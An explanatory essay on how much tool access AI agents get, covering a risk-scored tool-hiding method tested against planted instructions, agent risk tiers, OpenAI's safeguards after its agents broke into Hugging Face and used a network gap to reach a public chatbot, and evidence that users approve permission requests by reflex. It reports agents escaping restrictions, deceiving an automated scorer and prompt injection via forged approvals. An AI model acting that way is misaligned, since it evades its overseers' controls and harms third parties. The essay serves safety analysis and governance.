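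Suppose the maintenance agent could clear a disk either by deleting a folder, which takes one high-risk step, or by moving files to the holding folder, which takes three steps, one of them medium-risk. Each step adds 1 to the score, and the risk terms bring the totals to 1 + 4λ for deleting and 3 + λ for moving. The software chooses the option with the lower score, so it deletes the folder when λ is 0 and moves the files when λ exceeds two-thirds. At Iyer and Babu's default λ of 2, deleting scores 9 and moving scores 5.

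Iyer and Babu also require authorisations to come from a trusted step, such as a confirmation by the user or a check by the system itself. A ticket that reads "my manager has approved this" must not count as approval, because anyone can write a ticket.

### What the method achieved

Iyer and Babu tested this on simulated office work with 100 tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it. Instead of a model, they used a program written to follow a planted instruction whenever the tool named in the instruction was visible to the program.

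| Tools shown at each step | Risky tools visible, on average | Planted instructions that worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's wording | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those able to run at that point | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Those next in a sequence leading to the goal | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| The same, with risk and authorisation (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

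They then compared the last two methods on seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Every model made the harmful call in 25% of trials under the simpler method and in none under the full one. Every model also finished all the tasks that required an authorised risky action. The full method used about 17% more text per task, partly because it sometimes adds a confirmation step.

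The zero follows from the method's design, because a model can't call a tool that the harness withholds. The design also explains why the result was the same across models. The more informative finding is that the agents could still do their work, although this depended on the setting. With λ at 0.5, the method blocked half of the tasks that needed an authorised action. The 25% also reflects how the test was built, since Iyer and Babu put a dangerous shortcut in 20 of the 80 tasks. They have not yet tried the method on anyone else's benchmark.

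When the researchers let planted text forge an authorisation, the rate of harmful calls returned to 25%. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as authorisation, and some of the benchmark's criteria are lenient. For example, few offices would accept its rule that reading an email establishes approval to delete it.

The method offers no protection once a tool is properly visible to the model. An agent allowed to email a colleague can still put the wrong things in the message. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the method can also miss two tools that are dangerous only together, because it rates each tool's risk separately. Reading staff records counts as low risk, so the model can see that tool whenever it is useful. An office that adopted the method would still have to work out what the full set of tools can reach.

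Within those limits, hiding a tool seems better than asking a model not to use it. In Parkinson and colleagues' tests, asking worked about half the time at best.

### How much scrutiny an agent deserves

A company with hundreds of agents can't examine every request in the same depth. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts agents into three tiers so that the riskiest get the most attention. An assessor scores each agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the number of systems it reaches, the sensitivity of its data, the ways data can leave, and whether people can reverse its actions. An agent goes in the top tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or if it is fully autonomous and people only watch. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension goes in the lowest tier, and most others go in the middle.

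Agents in the lowest tier need documentation and logs. The middle tier adds measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, and the top tier adds checks by an outside party. A group of agents is placed in the tier of its riskiest member, and the assessor repeats the assessment whenever an agent's tools change.

Letting one high score decide is a sound precaution, because in an average, eleven reassuring answers would offset an alarming one. Liu and colleagues also calculate the average, which they say helps separate the lower two tiers. Under their published rules it can't, because an agent without a 3 needs some 2s to average 1.5 or more, and a single 2 already places it in the middle tier.

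The drawback is that many agents can land in the top tier. If each of the twelve dimensions had an independent 10% chance of a high score, 72% of agents would be there (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which would make the share smaller. If the office counts home addresses as regulated data, the maintenance agent is already in the top tier, and it would stay there whether it was given the disk-space tool, the shell or control of the approved list. The tier is therefore a reason to review this agent carefully, but the office can't use it to decide which of the three requests to grant.

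### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI went through something like the office's exercise on a much larger scale after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then considered each research workload separately before letting it resume. It also reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

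The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It says the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used, though this varied a lot between workloads. At that rate, a developer with a fixed supply of computing power gets about 17% less work from its models (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83).

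These measures did not prevent another failure on 20 September, when an agent was practising web searches in training. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web and intended it to have no live connection, but a configuration error left a gap in the network restrictions. The agent used the gap to ask a public chatbot questions. This is a borderline case between circumventing a restriction and using access left open, because the restrictions were working but did not cover everything.

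IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the assumption about monitoring held. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the monitor noticed the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours. Most of the delay therefore came after the review had begun. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

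OpenAI has since shortened the time it takes to stop a model's work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the company's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the system automatically pauses the work if a model does reach the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The automatic pause matters more, because a quick halt saves little time if people take two hours to order it.

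Search over a stored copy of the web is a good example of a narrower tool that meets most of the need. A model can use it to learn to look things up, but not to practise on pages that change or respond. It still doesn't guarantee isolation. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the new boundaries, and that they found weaknesses. OpenAI now repeats such tests continually.

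OpenAI also wants developers to justify access in writing before they use it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the September pause, argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier training run of this kind. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases like those used in aviation. Its stricter evidence requirements have slowed releases, and it held back models including GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time.

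OpenAI gives a model more tools as it moves from research to internal use. In research, the model works in isolation. When employees start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls a major change in risk. At that stage the company relies less on isolation and more on alignment and monitoring, so it requires tests of both beforehand. Testing first is sensible, but the most consequential permissions then depend on evidence about alignment and monitoring, which is the hardest kind to get. The behaviour that led OpenAI to withdraw its long-running model first appeared in internal use, after the tests.

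### Restrictions that people get around

Tools are very valuable to users, and so is letting an agent work without interruption. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that teams and businesses using auto mode, in which software instead of the user reviews the agent's actions, submit about 25% more code changes. Few managers would ignore that difference, though some of it may exist because keener users were more likely to adopt the feature.

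Restricting a useful tool may make people less safe if they respond by switching to a product with weaker safeguards or approving whatever appears on the screen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users could answer constant permission requests, set up a sandbox that needed new configuration for every added ability, or turn off all the requests, which the company considers unsafe in most situations. A busy programmer might understandably choose the last option. It is much less clear how many people would switch to a less safe product, so that part of the objection to restrictions is mostly a guess.

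The evidence is better on whether users approve requests out of habit. According to Anthropic's August figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites 93% from the company's earlier data. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

An experiment by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. Hyrax, a technology blog, reports that people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse during the session. Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, so an independent test would be useful. But even if people's true rate were three times as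 high, they would still miss more than half of the commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. Some users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than because they see a danger, but even then they have evidently read it.

A person who approves every installation in the office is almost no safeguard by the end of a long day. It is better for the manager to focus on a few important decisions, such as whether to add a new program to the approved list. A classifier could review the routine actions, but a model working against the office would look for the 11% that the classifier misses.

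The evidence also weakens the case against restrictions in general. Having to answer the same question over and over wears people out. A narrow tool with a narrow credential, such as the disk-space tool, requires no such questions because the administrator settled them when setting it up.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats access to tools as one sign of how risky a model is. Annex XIII lists the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a status that brings extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. One criterion, the model's capabilities, includes "the tools it has access to". The European Commission can therefore consider tool access when deciding whether to place a model in this stricter category, but the annex does not forbid any tool.

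The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists sources of systemic risk under capabilities, propensities and affordances, much as Sharkey and colleagues did in 2023, and includes access to tools among the affordances. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider a model's tools as a source of risk in their own right.

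California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover their internal use of models and the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European rules, therefore applies to some internal uses as well as to released models.

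Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model using deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This category is narrow and may exclude incidents that reveal a serious weakness in the developer's safeguards. For example, an agent that openly exploits a gap in a network restriction deceives nobody, and in the Hugging Face attack most of the known deception was aimed at an automated scorer.

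New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version follows California's law closely, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Older laws may matter as much. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over its escaped agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. EconoTimes reports that the state counts at least 80 escapes and wants a court to order safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims. If one accepts them, a developer's reasons for giving a model access, and its record of checking those reasons, could become evidence in a trial.

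The frontier laws apply to companies that build the most powerful models, so they don't cover an office that only runs a maintenance agent. The office may be responsible under privacy law if the home addresses get out, but it decides for itself which tools to give the agent.
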